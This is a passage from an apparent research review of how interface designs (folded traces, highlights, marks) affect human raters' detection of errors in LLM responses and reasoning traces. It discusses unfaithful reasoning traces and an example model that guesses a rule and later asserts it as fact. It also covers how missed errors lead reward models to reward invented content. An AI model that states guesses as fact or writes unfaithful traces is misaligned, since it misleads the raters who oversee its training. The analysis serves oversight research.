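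*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often people review a model's reasoning. Of the 16 chatbot users asked, two said they never did, nine rarely (one to three times in ten), two about half the time, two usually, and one always.

If "rarely" counts as 20 per cent and "usually" as 75 per cent, these answers average about one third. If 60 per cent of those who looked at A's trace noticed the guess, the detection rate would be about 20 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the 16 people were describing their everyday chatbot use from memory. Paid raters might look more often, or less often if they had many pairs to finish.

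Experienced users may also look at reasoning traces more often. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited people who knew reasoning models well for an early survey, and eight of the nine reviewed traces sometimes or often. Even this group complained that traces were long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model went back and corrected itself.

Pang and colleagues' prototype, Hippo, draws a reasoning trace as a tree and has a button that collapses a branch into a summary. None of the 16 participants used the button while the tree was growing, and only three used it afterwards. Participants said they wanted to see all the steps as they appeared, although one suggested a tree that starts collapsed and lets people open the parts they want.

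Hippo's tree is open by default, while a folded trace is closed. People who rarely open traces in ordinary products and rarely close them in Hippo may just be keeping the default. If so, the default could matter more than whether there is a button to open or close the trace.

To isolate the effect of folding, an experiment would have to show the same trace open to some raters, folded to others, and not at all to a third group. Researchers could plant some errors in the final answers and others that only the trace reveals, then record who opened the folded trace. If the folded group caught more of the answer errors but fewer of the trace errors than the open group, folding would have shifted attention from the trace to the answer. The studies below don't make this comparison, but they show how people cope with traces in other layouts.

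### Redrawing short worked solutions

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence that layout can help people find errors. The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, each randomly assigned to one of four displays. They checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, said whether each was correct, and identified the wrong step if it wasn't. The solutions had four to seven steps, and the errors were planted.

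One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The plain version explains the solution in paragraphs. The highlighted version shows one step at a time beside the problem and a list of its numbers, each in a separate colour. The program version presents the steps as lines of simplified code. The graph version draws the numbers as boxes and the calculations as links, so the boxes for 10 tiles and 6 inches might link to a box for a width of 5 feet.

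| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays raised accuracy significantly compared with plain text, but did not differ significantly from one another. Participants were slightly faster with them, though no difference in time between any two displays was significant. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a mistake.

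Zhou and colleagues describe the first column as error detection in their abstract, but it also includes correct solutions. Each participant saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one, so someone who marked every solution as faulty would have scored 90 per cent, more than any of the four groups. The paper plots how often people accepted the correct solution but doesn't give the false-alarm rates as numbers.

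The overall scores still put limits on the detection rates. If d is the share of faulty solutions that people caught and c is the share of correct ones they accepted, then:

accuracy = 0.9d + 0.1c

Since c must be between 0 and 1, the plain-text group caught between 70.6 and 81.7 per cent of the faulty solutions, and the graph group caught between 84.0 and 95.1 per cent. The graph group therefore caught more errors whatever its false-alarm rate, although its members may also have been more inclined to judge any solution faulty. The ranges for the other two displays overlap with the plain-text range.

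The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because a person who objected to everything and picked a step at random would be right only about 14 to 25 per cent of the time. The rise from 66.1 to 85.2 per cent suggests that people with the graph understood more of the solutions and were not just more suspicious.

It is harder to tell which feature helped, because the interactive displays added colours, a list of figures and a side-by-side layout all at once. Showing one step at a time was probably not essential, because the program display did about as well without it. A rater who sees one step at a time may also have trouble spotting a conflict with an earlier step. This problem was harder for Ought's judges, who saw isolated steps of an argument, because they could not go back.

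The coloured figures were inspired by Highlighted Chain of Thought, which made students miss more wrong answers. Perhaps the results differed because people who find errors in nearly every solution learn to keep looking. In ordinary use, where most steps are correct, the same colours might reassure readers.

The task was also much easier than reading a long trace. Undergraduates could probably have solved the problems themselves, and they had to consider every step. A preference rater given a 100-step trace can skip most of it and still choose a response.

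### Understanding a trace and finding its errors

Felder and colleagues tested a system called ReTrace on longer reasoning traces. It uses a language model to divide each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, reaching a first solution and checking it. Each phase first appears as a one-sentence summary. Clicking on the summary opens smaller parts, and clicking on those opens the original text. ReTrace also presents the trace in a new layout.

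Eighteen people from a university each used three displays: plain text, a timeline, and a set of nested boxes. They reviewed traces from DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, on an arithmetic problem, a reading question, and a logic puzzle.

| Measure | Plain text | Timeline | Nested boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries, median out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking, median | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
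| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Ease of the task, median out of 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

ReTrace mostly did better in the first four rows, which cover how well people understood the trace and how hard they found it. However, people estimated the amount of checking much better with ReTrace because a chart displayed the answer. All but one participant preferred ReTrace to plain text. The task took about the same time with all three displays.

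The last row is the closest to error detection, and it shows no improvement. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One question was how many hair clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Since 17 of 18 people were right on plain text, there was little room for improvement, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

The study does give a reason to fold parts of a trace. Checking and refinement made up 65.3 per cent of the steps in the arithmetic trace and 88.3 per cent in the reading trace. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. If an interface folded only repeated checks, raters could save a lot of reading and might lose little. But the software would have to recognise repeated checks, and a repeated check might contain the only sign that the model was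 unsure.

Hippo is designed to make such signs easier to see. A language model looks for points in the trace that depend on something the user knows, such as a travel budget, and the tree pauses there so the user can supply it. For a library question, a similar tool could pause at A's assumption about DVDs. Hippo also links sentences in the final answer to related parts of the trace, so a reader who hovered over the DVD rule might be led to that assumption.

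Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a plain, editable trace by having 16 people use both to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in their parents' finances. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the plain trace. With Hippo, they also felt more in control and found the reasoning easier to understand. These results are self-reported, and the dilemmas had no correct answers to check them against.

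ReasonDiag, the system in Chen and colleagues' study, also marks suspected errors in the trace. It splits the trace into sentences and identifies which ones depend on others. It then checks factual claims by searching the web and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow. Suspect steps appear in red on two diagrams, with links to the later steps that rely on them.

In one case study, a participant examined a trace about how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977. The model first gave some statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure", but later repeated them as fact without finding new evidence. A could likewise repeat its guess about DVDs as fact. A rater who opened only the last part of the trace would then see the 7-day loan as settled.

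ReasonDiag might catch that guess, because it flags a factual claim when it finds conflicting sources or none at all. For the same reason, it also flags many correct steps. In a test on 13 traces, it found 80 per cent of the errors on average, but only 31 per cent of its flags were right. A simpler method, prompting GPT-5 about each sentence, found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its flags were right. On one trace with 154 checkable statements, about 95 per cent of ReasonDiag's flags were wrong, mainly because it misjudged an early statement and then flagged others that depended on it.

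The researchers accept more false alarms for much the same reason Zouhar and colleagues did in translation, and preference raters face the same risk. Because flags spread from one step to the next, one early mistake by the tool could make a sound response look full of errors.

Sixteen participants used ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, though some found the diagrams hard to read when many links crossed. They did not do the same task with plain text, and the study does not report how many errors they found. The evidence that ReasonDiag improves error detection is therefore weaker than that of Zhou and colleagues, even though the study's traces were closer in length to those that raters would see.

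### When a convincing trace supports a wrong answer

One objection to showing traces at all is that fluent reasoning may persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with five groups of 25 people who had finished secondary school. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to Indian engineering entrance exam questions that were meant to be too hard for participants to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

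One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. The table adds d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones and is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
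|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they are right. However, its figures show an increase only for right answers. People accepted wrong answers 54.0 per cent of the time with traces and 54.2 per cent without any explanation. Traces also raised d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

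The paper's results on false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, support the same conclusion. False trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, for people who saw only the answer. It was 43.6 per cent with summaries, 41.9 per cent with traces and 40.9 per cent with arguments on both sides.

These differences are also uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. Every difference in the column for wrong answers is smaller than that, including the apparent advantage of seeing both sides. Si and colleagues' older experiment found a clearer trade-off with two-sided explanations.

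The danger of a convincing trace is clearer within the group that saw traces. After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They had accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they said yes and 35.6 per cent when they said no. Their judgements were correct 55.8 per cent of the time when they said yes and 66.7 per cent when they said no.

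Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasive reasoning makes people worse at detecting errors. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Confusing traces may also have been more common on harder questions, which the model more often got wrong. In that case, tidying up a confusing trace could remove a useful warning.

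In one of the study's examples, the full trace for a calculus question contains repeated doubts about the method, with phrases such as "But wait", and then a check of the result. The summary presents the same solution as a straightforward series of steps. The summarising model was instructed to give key events and outcomes in fewer than 250 words, which left little room for doubts that were later resolved. A summary of A's trace under the same instructions would probably keep the 7-day loan and omit the admission that it was a guess.

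Even so, people who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw full traces, and also fewer right ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment gives no clear evidence that replacing a trace with a summary makes people miss more errors, at least when they cannot check the answer themselves.

Showing more of a model's reasoning does not affect trust consistently either. In Felder and colleagues' study, some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check itself, while most others trusted it more because they felt they understood it. In Pang and colleagues' study, seven participants read the final answer more cautiously after using Hippo, seven read it less cautiously, and two saw no difference.

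### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

A more basic objection is that a reasoning trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the process that led to the model's answer. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models did not always follow their written reasoning, and others that found only a loose connection between a correct trace and a correct answer. If a trace is unfaithful, a rater could check every line and still learn little about why the model gave that answer.

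People's sense of understanding is a poor guide to faithfulness. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants said the full trace helped them see how the AI reached its answer in 56.5 per cent of cases, compared with 83.0 per cent for the one-sided argument. A different model had written that argument afterwards from the question and answer alone, so it could not have described how the first model worked.

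A clearer layout cannot show whether a reasoning trace matches the model's internal process, and Felder and colleagues say explicitly that ReTrace makes no claim about this. A graph may even make the match harder to judge, because arrows between steps suggest that each one caused the next. The software that draws the graph can also parse the trace incorrectly, adding another possible source of error for the rater.

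For preference raters, however, a trace can be useful without being faithful. A's trace includes an admission that the rules don't cover DVDs, but its final answer includes a DVD rule. That mismatch gives the rater a reason to check the 7-day figure, whether or not the trace is faithful. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study likewise found faulty steps by reading the mathematics, without needing to know how it was produced.

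A trace with no sign of doubt, however, is only weak evidence that the model didn't guess, because the model may guess without saying so. Raters can use a trace to find claims that need checking, but the absence of doubt is not a reason to skip the check. If the model had instead written in A's trace that the library's website gave a 7-day limit for DVDs, unfolding the trace would make the guess more believable, and the rater would have to check the library's own rules to learn that no such limit exists.

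## The argument that raters only cut corners elsewhere

A folded trace, a faded claim and an unmarked sentence all give raters a reason to look somewhere else. This suggests a general argument against all four designs, with four premises:

1. Raters will spend only a limited amount of effort on each comparison.
2. They spend it where the interface points.
3. They therefore read the rest less carefully.
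4. Serious errors also lie in the rest.

The argument concludes that the design moves missed errors to another part of the text and does not reduce their number.

This conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because none of them gives the size of the effect. As the detection formula shows, raters can miss more unmarked errors and still catch more errors in total. The conclusion holds only if the losses on unmarked errors are at least as large as the gains on marked ones.

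### Whether raters' effort is fixed

The first premise describes satisficing, and there is evidence that the limit on how much effort people will make can change. In the DeepMind experiments, people spent more time on each sentence with any of the displays than without help, and raters using DxHF took 18 seconds longer per comparison.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an explanation. Vasconcelos also led the study of highlighted computer code, but this one is about mazes. The researchers propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. A simple way to write this is that a rater checks a claim if:

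chance that the claim is wrong × benefit of catching the error > cost of checking

An interface that makes checking easier could lead raters to check claims they would otherwise have let pass, so they would do more checking in total.

In the first experiment, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the path instead of solving the maze.

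On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the highlighted path. On mazes of 50 by 50, they accepted fewer with the path. The researchers suggest that the path saves little work when the maze is easy to solve anyway, although they had expected it to help on the medium mazes too. In later experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check and when correct answers paid more.

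The result is encouraging because comparing two long responses is hard. But the researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how much they checked in total. The mazes also had no unmarked errors for people to miss, because the AI's exit was right if the highlighted path crossed no wall. In a long response, a highlighted sentence can be right while an unhighlighted one is wrong.

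Under the cost-benefit account, displacement could also happen without any limit on effort. Marks may make a rater think unmarked text is less likely to be wrong. The rater would then stop checking some unmarked claims, even with plenty of time left.

A fixed time limit doesn't guarantee that raters will check other claims less, either. Suppose a rater has 10 minutes for 20 claims and needs two minutes to check each one. On a plain screen, the rater checks five claims at random. A tool then marks four of the 20 and cuts the time for checking a marked claim to 30 seconds. The rater checks those four in two minutes and uses the remaining eight minutes to check four unmarked claims. On the plain screen, an average of four of the five checks would have been on unmarked claims, so those claims get as many checks as before, while the total rises from five to eight.

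More generally, if a rater has time T for N claims, checking the marked claims takes no time from the rest as long as each check takes no longer than T/N. This holds however many claims the tool marks. For two 40-sentence responses, with one claim per sentence and 15 minutes to spend, T/N is about 11 seconds. A rater might compare "21 days" with a rule already on the screen in that time, but Si and colleagues' participants took a minute or more per claim. So the first premise is a real problem on long responses unless each check is very quick.

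### What marks do to the search for everything else

Most of the evidence on the second and third premises comes from studies of people searching pictures. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reports that cues helped people find targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were partly reliable.

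*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on similar displays, describes how a system that can mark only some of the targets turns one search into two, one for the marked targets and one for the rest. A rater looking for marked and unmarked errors also has to do both searches.

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) conclude from earlier research that the most helpful cues may also do the most harm. They cite Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), who had 56 people search a room of 48 objects, either unaided or with cues in a headset, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*. They also cite a 1993 study of X-rays, in which people found more tumours inside the marked areas but fewer outside them when suspicious areas had complete circles around them rather than broken outlines.

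In their own experiments, Müller and colleagues tracked people's eyes to record where they looked as well as what they missed. Participants searched images of a chocolate mould with 81 bars for a single small fault. Before each image, a message gave a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". For half the images, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The table gives results for the faulty images in the second experiment, in which each of 30 people saw 100 such images under each condition.

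| Position of the box | Faults missed with the verdict only | Faults missed with the verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| On the fault (70 images) | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| On a sound bar (15 images) | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| No box, because the verdict was "okay" (15 images) | 43.1% | 50.9% |

The difference in the middle row was statistically significant, but the one in the last row was not. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the fault on 53.6 per cent of these images, down from 74.9 per cent. That 21-point fall is close to the 25-point rise in misses, so most of the extra misses were probably faults that people never looked at.

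These results support the second and third premises but not the conclusion. When the rows are weighted by number of images, people caught 66 per cent of faults without boxes and 83 per cent with them. The boxes raised detection by 30.8 percentage points on marked faults and lowered it by an average of 16.3 points on unmarked faults. If those effects stayed the same, boxes would raise overall detection whenever they marked more than about 35 per cent of the faults (16.3 / (30.8 + 16.3)). People were also faster with boxes, at 2.2 seconds per image instead of 3.4.

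The comparison is with an AI verdict, not a plain image. But in the first experiment, people made about as many errors with the verdict alone as with no AI help. They made fewer errors with boxes than in either of those conditions.

Müller and colleagues' study can support the argument even though it found little sign of over-reliance. For the images in the middle row, the AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct. Participants looked inside the box, saw a bar with no fault and often concluded that the AI had made a mistake. They rejected a correct verdict, which is under-reliance, and missed a fault outside the box, which is displacement.

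A defender of marks could accept the third premise but deny that it describes a fault. If unmarked text contains fewer errors, it makes sense to read it less carefully. Müller and colleagues ask whether a factory should put much effort into finding the one faulty bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed. The answer depends on how serious a missed error would be, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

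The chocolate images were also simpler than text, since people can see a crack in a bar at a glance but have to read and understand a sentence to find a mistake in it. Müller and colleagues mention another study in which moulds could have several faults, and a few participants stopped searching after a highlight showed them one. Preference raters may have more reason to stop, because a single clear error can seem to settle which response is better.

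### Experts who corrected the tool but added less

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested a task much closer to marking errors in a response. Eighteen clinicians read medical notes, marked each clinical term and linked it to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second part, most of them started from notes in which software had already marked and labelled about three quarters of the terms.

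The clinicians were fairly good at correcting these suggestions. When the software had marked the right words but labelled them wrongly, the median clinician kept the wrong label 17 per cent of the time. They were worse at adding terms the software had left out. Clinicians with suggestions marked a median of 58 per cent of those terms, compared with 74 per cent for clinicians without suggestions.

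Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in this part, so comparing the groups is weaker than comparing each clinician with their own earlier work. In the first part, when nobody had terms marked in advance, the researchers recorded what share of the same kind of terms each person found. From that part to this one, the share fell by an average of 12 percentage points among clinicians who received suggestions and rose by 4 among those who did not.

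Even so, the suggestions probably raised the total number of terms clinicians found. Clinicians kept more than 99 per cent of the fully correct suggestions, while those without suggestions found a median of 89 per cent of the same terms. If those figures applied to all the suggested terms, clinicians would find about 89 per cent of terms with suggestions (0.76 × 99 + 0.24 × 58) and 85 per cent without (0.76 × 89 + 0.24 × 74). Levy and colleagues also report a slightly higher total with suggestions.

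The clinicians did not notice the change in their own work. All of them said the suggestions made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote that the unmarked text was easier to scan, but this clinician found 68 per cent of the remaining terms before the suggestions and 58 per cent with them. A questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to look for displacement among raters.

The first part of the study tested a different kind of help, in which clinicians chose a term themselves and the software then offered ten possible labels. This cut the median time for choosing a label from six seconds to three, and clinicians with the standard list marked more terms than those without it. They also judged the list well, searching beyond it 17 per cent of the time when it contained the right label and 85 per cent of the time when it did not.

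The difference may be that this software waited until the clinician had decided where to look. For preference raters, that favours showing evidence when they click on a sentence over displaying marks from the start. Some risk remains. When the researchers deleted correct labels that the software could normally find, clinicians searched for them less often than for labels it usually missed. They marked and labelled 53 per cent of these terms correctly, compared with 76 per cent in the other groups.

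### Errors in the rest and their effect on training

Tools often miss the errors that people also find hard, such as the breast cancers that the software did not mark in Alberdi and colleagues' study. Raters most need to read carefully to catch these errors. This weakens the obvious objection to the fourth premise, which is that if designers mark the most likely and most serious errors, raters who neglect the rest will miss only a few minor ones.

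An overlooked error can do more harm in training than a faulty bar that passes factory inspection, because a preference label can affect everything the model writes later. When raters reject responses with marked errors, the model learns to avoid those errors. If they overlook an unmarked error, the reward model isn't trained to penalise it, and may even reward it if it makes a response look better. In the library example, if raters choose A because it covers DVDs and never open its trace, the model learns to invent a rule rather than leave it out.

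Training could also turn a helpful tool into a harmful one. In the earlier example, a tool that marked 70 of 100 errors raised overall detection from 50 to 65 per cent. Suppose training on the raters' choices then removes 60 of the markable errors and none of the others. The tool can now mark only 10 of the remaining 40. If raters still catch 80 per cent of marked errors and 30 per cent of unmarked ones, overall detection falls to 42.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent on the plain screen. The responses contain fewer errors, but most of those left are unmarked, so raters tend to miss them. A company would need to measure the tool's coverage again each time the model changed.

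Levy and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop in their task. If clinicians leave out terms that the software missed, a model trained on their work may learn that those words are not clinical terms. The researchers did not train such a model, so their study doesn't show how large the effect would be. They suggest training methods that allow for people's known mistakes. To use these methods, a company would have to know how often raters miss unmarked errors.

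### A first judgement before the marks appear

The most direct evidence on this countermeasure is Kunar's mammogram experiment, in which one in ten images contained a cancer. Twenty students each judged 1,000 images with computer marks visible from the start. They also judged 1,000 images without marks, then saw the marks and gave a final answer.

| Cancers missed | Marks from the start | Marks after a first judgement |
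|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 29% | 21% |
| Correctly marked cancers | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not change significantly. The gain came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. For cancers on images with no mark, the two methods did not differ significantly, so a first judgement may not help with errors that a tool misses completely.

Part of the gain may also be misleading. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who changed their answer because of a misplaced mark would be counted as correct without finding the cancer. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to click on the target. But if people had just trusted misplaced marks more, false alarms on healthy images should have risen too.

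The second look took an average of 0.52 seconds, after a first look of 1.25 seconds. For preference raters, the first look would take up more time than the second, because they would have to read both responses before seeing any marks. That would lose most of the time the marks save. Raters might also skim on the first look. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people covered less of an image on the first look when they knew that marks would follow, as if they were relying on the marks to catch what they missed. DxHF already shows the full responses before the lists of claims, but its experiments did not test whether that order matters.

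Making the marks optional takes less work but can lead people to miss more. In another of Kunar's experiments, students gave a first answer and could then choose to see the marks, which they did for only 34 per cent of images. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks were always visible, though their false alarms fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work on methods that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer, such as a delay before its explanation appears. These methods made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

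### Marks that favour recall

A tool that marks anything suspicious leaves fewer errors in unmarked text, but it can make many false marks and still miss errors. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), nineteen radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that an earlier screening had not reported. The detection software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82 per cent of the healthy cases, but it correctly located only 16 of the 31 cancers.

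With the marks, radiologists identified cancer in 42.1 per cent of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2 per cent. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9 per cent of readings, up from 16.9 per cent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.50 without marks and 0.51 with them, which means the radiologists became more willing to recall women but hardly better at telling who had cancer. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger study from 2015, covering 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from the software then in use.

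False marks also take time. Levy and colleagues' clinicians spent an average of five seconds on each suggestion that marked the wrong words, and kept about a third of them. The researchers therefore recommend that software that marks text in advance should favour precision, meaning that most of its marks are right, even if it misses more. Zouhar and colleagues made the opposite choice for translators, but favouring precision may suit preference raters better, since they can leave wrong marks on the screen.

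### Random checks of unmarked text

An interface could also require raters to judge a few randomly chosen unmarked sentences, though none of the experiments above tried this. Suppose two responses contain 60 unmarked sentences, three of which have errors. If a rater checks six of the 60, the sample has about a 28 per cent chance of including an error. At a minute per sentence, this adds six minutes to a task that should take 10 to 15. Random checks are therefore a slow way to catch errors in any single comparison.

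These checks are more useful for measuring displacement. Six checks on each of 300 comparisons would take 30 hours and cover about 90 unmarked errors. If a second person made the checks, the company could calculate the share of those errors that the first rater had already reported, which is the detection rate for unmarked errors. With about 90 more unmarked errors from a plain-screen group, the company would have enough data to detect a large fall in that rate.

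Raters who know that someone may check the unmarked text also have more reason to read it, especially if their pay depends on the result. This would fit the maze experiment in which higher rewards made people accept fewer wrong answers, although people may respond differently to a long text.

### Planted errors in folded sections

Planted errors can keep raters alert as well as test them. Kunar cites an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Adding errors to routine work makes them more common, so raters should miss a smaller share. This is consistent with Yeh's finding that people noticed more unexpected targets when cues were less reliable, and with Zouhar and colleagues' finding that translators were more sceptical just after a planted error.

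Levy and colleagues proposed planting wrong suggestions and alerting people who accept them, but did not test this. In a study that Kunar describes, researchers measured misses in real clinical work by slipping a mammogram with a known cancer into a routine reading session. Trained readers missed it 30 per cent of the time.

Planting an error in a folded trace would test whether raters open the trace and whether they notice the error. Telling them afterwards what they missed would give them a reason to open the next one. Pairs with planted errors should not go into the training data, because the error may have changed the rater's choice. If one pair in 20 contains a planted error, about 5 per cent of rating time produces no usable labels, and somebody also has to write the errors.

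### A required reading of the whole text

Requiring raters to read both responses in full does the most to remove the third premise, but it also restores the reading burden. Two 40-sentence responses, at 20 words a sentence, total 1,600 words and take nearly seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An interface can make raters scroll to the end or wait for a timer, but neither guarantees careful reading.

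Reading responses in full would help most when raters miss errors because they never look at them, as seems to have happened with the chocolate bars. It would help less with other misses. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) review evidence that people often fail to notice things in plain view, including typos in text they are reading. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* notes that radiologists miss some cancers because they see them but dismiss them as harmless. In the library example, a rater could read every word about unlimited renewals and still accept the claim, because nothing in either response contradicts it.
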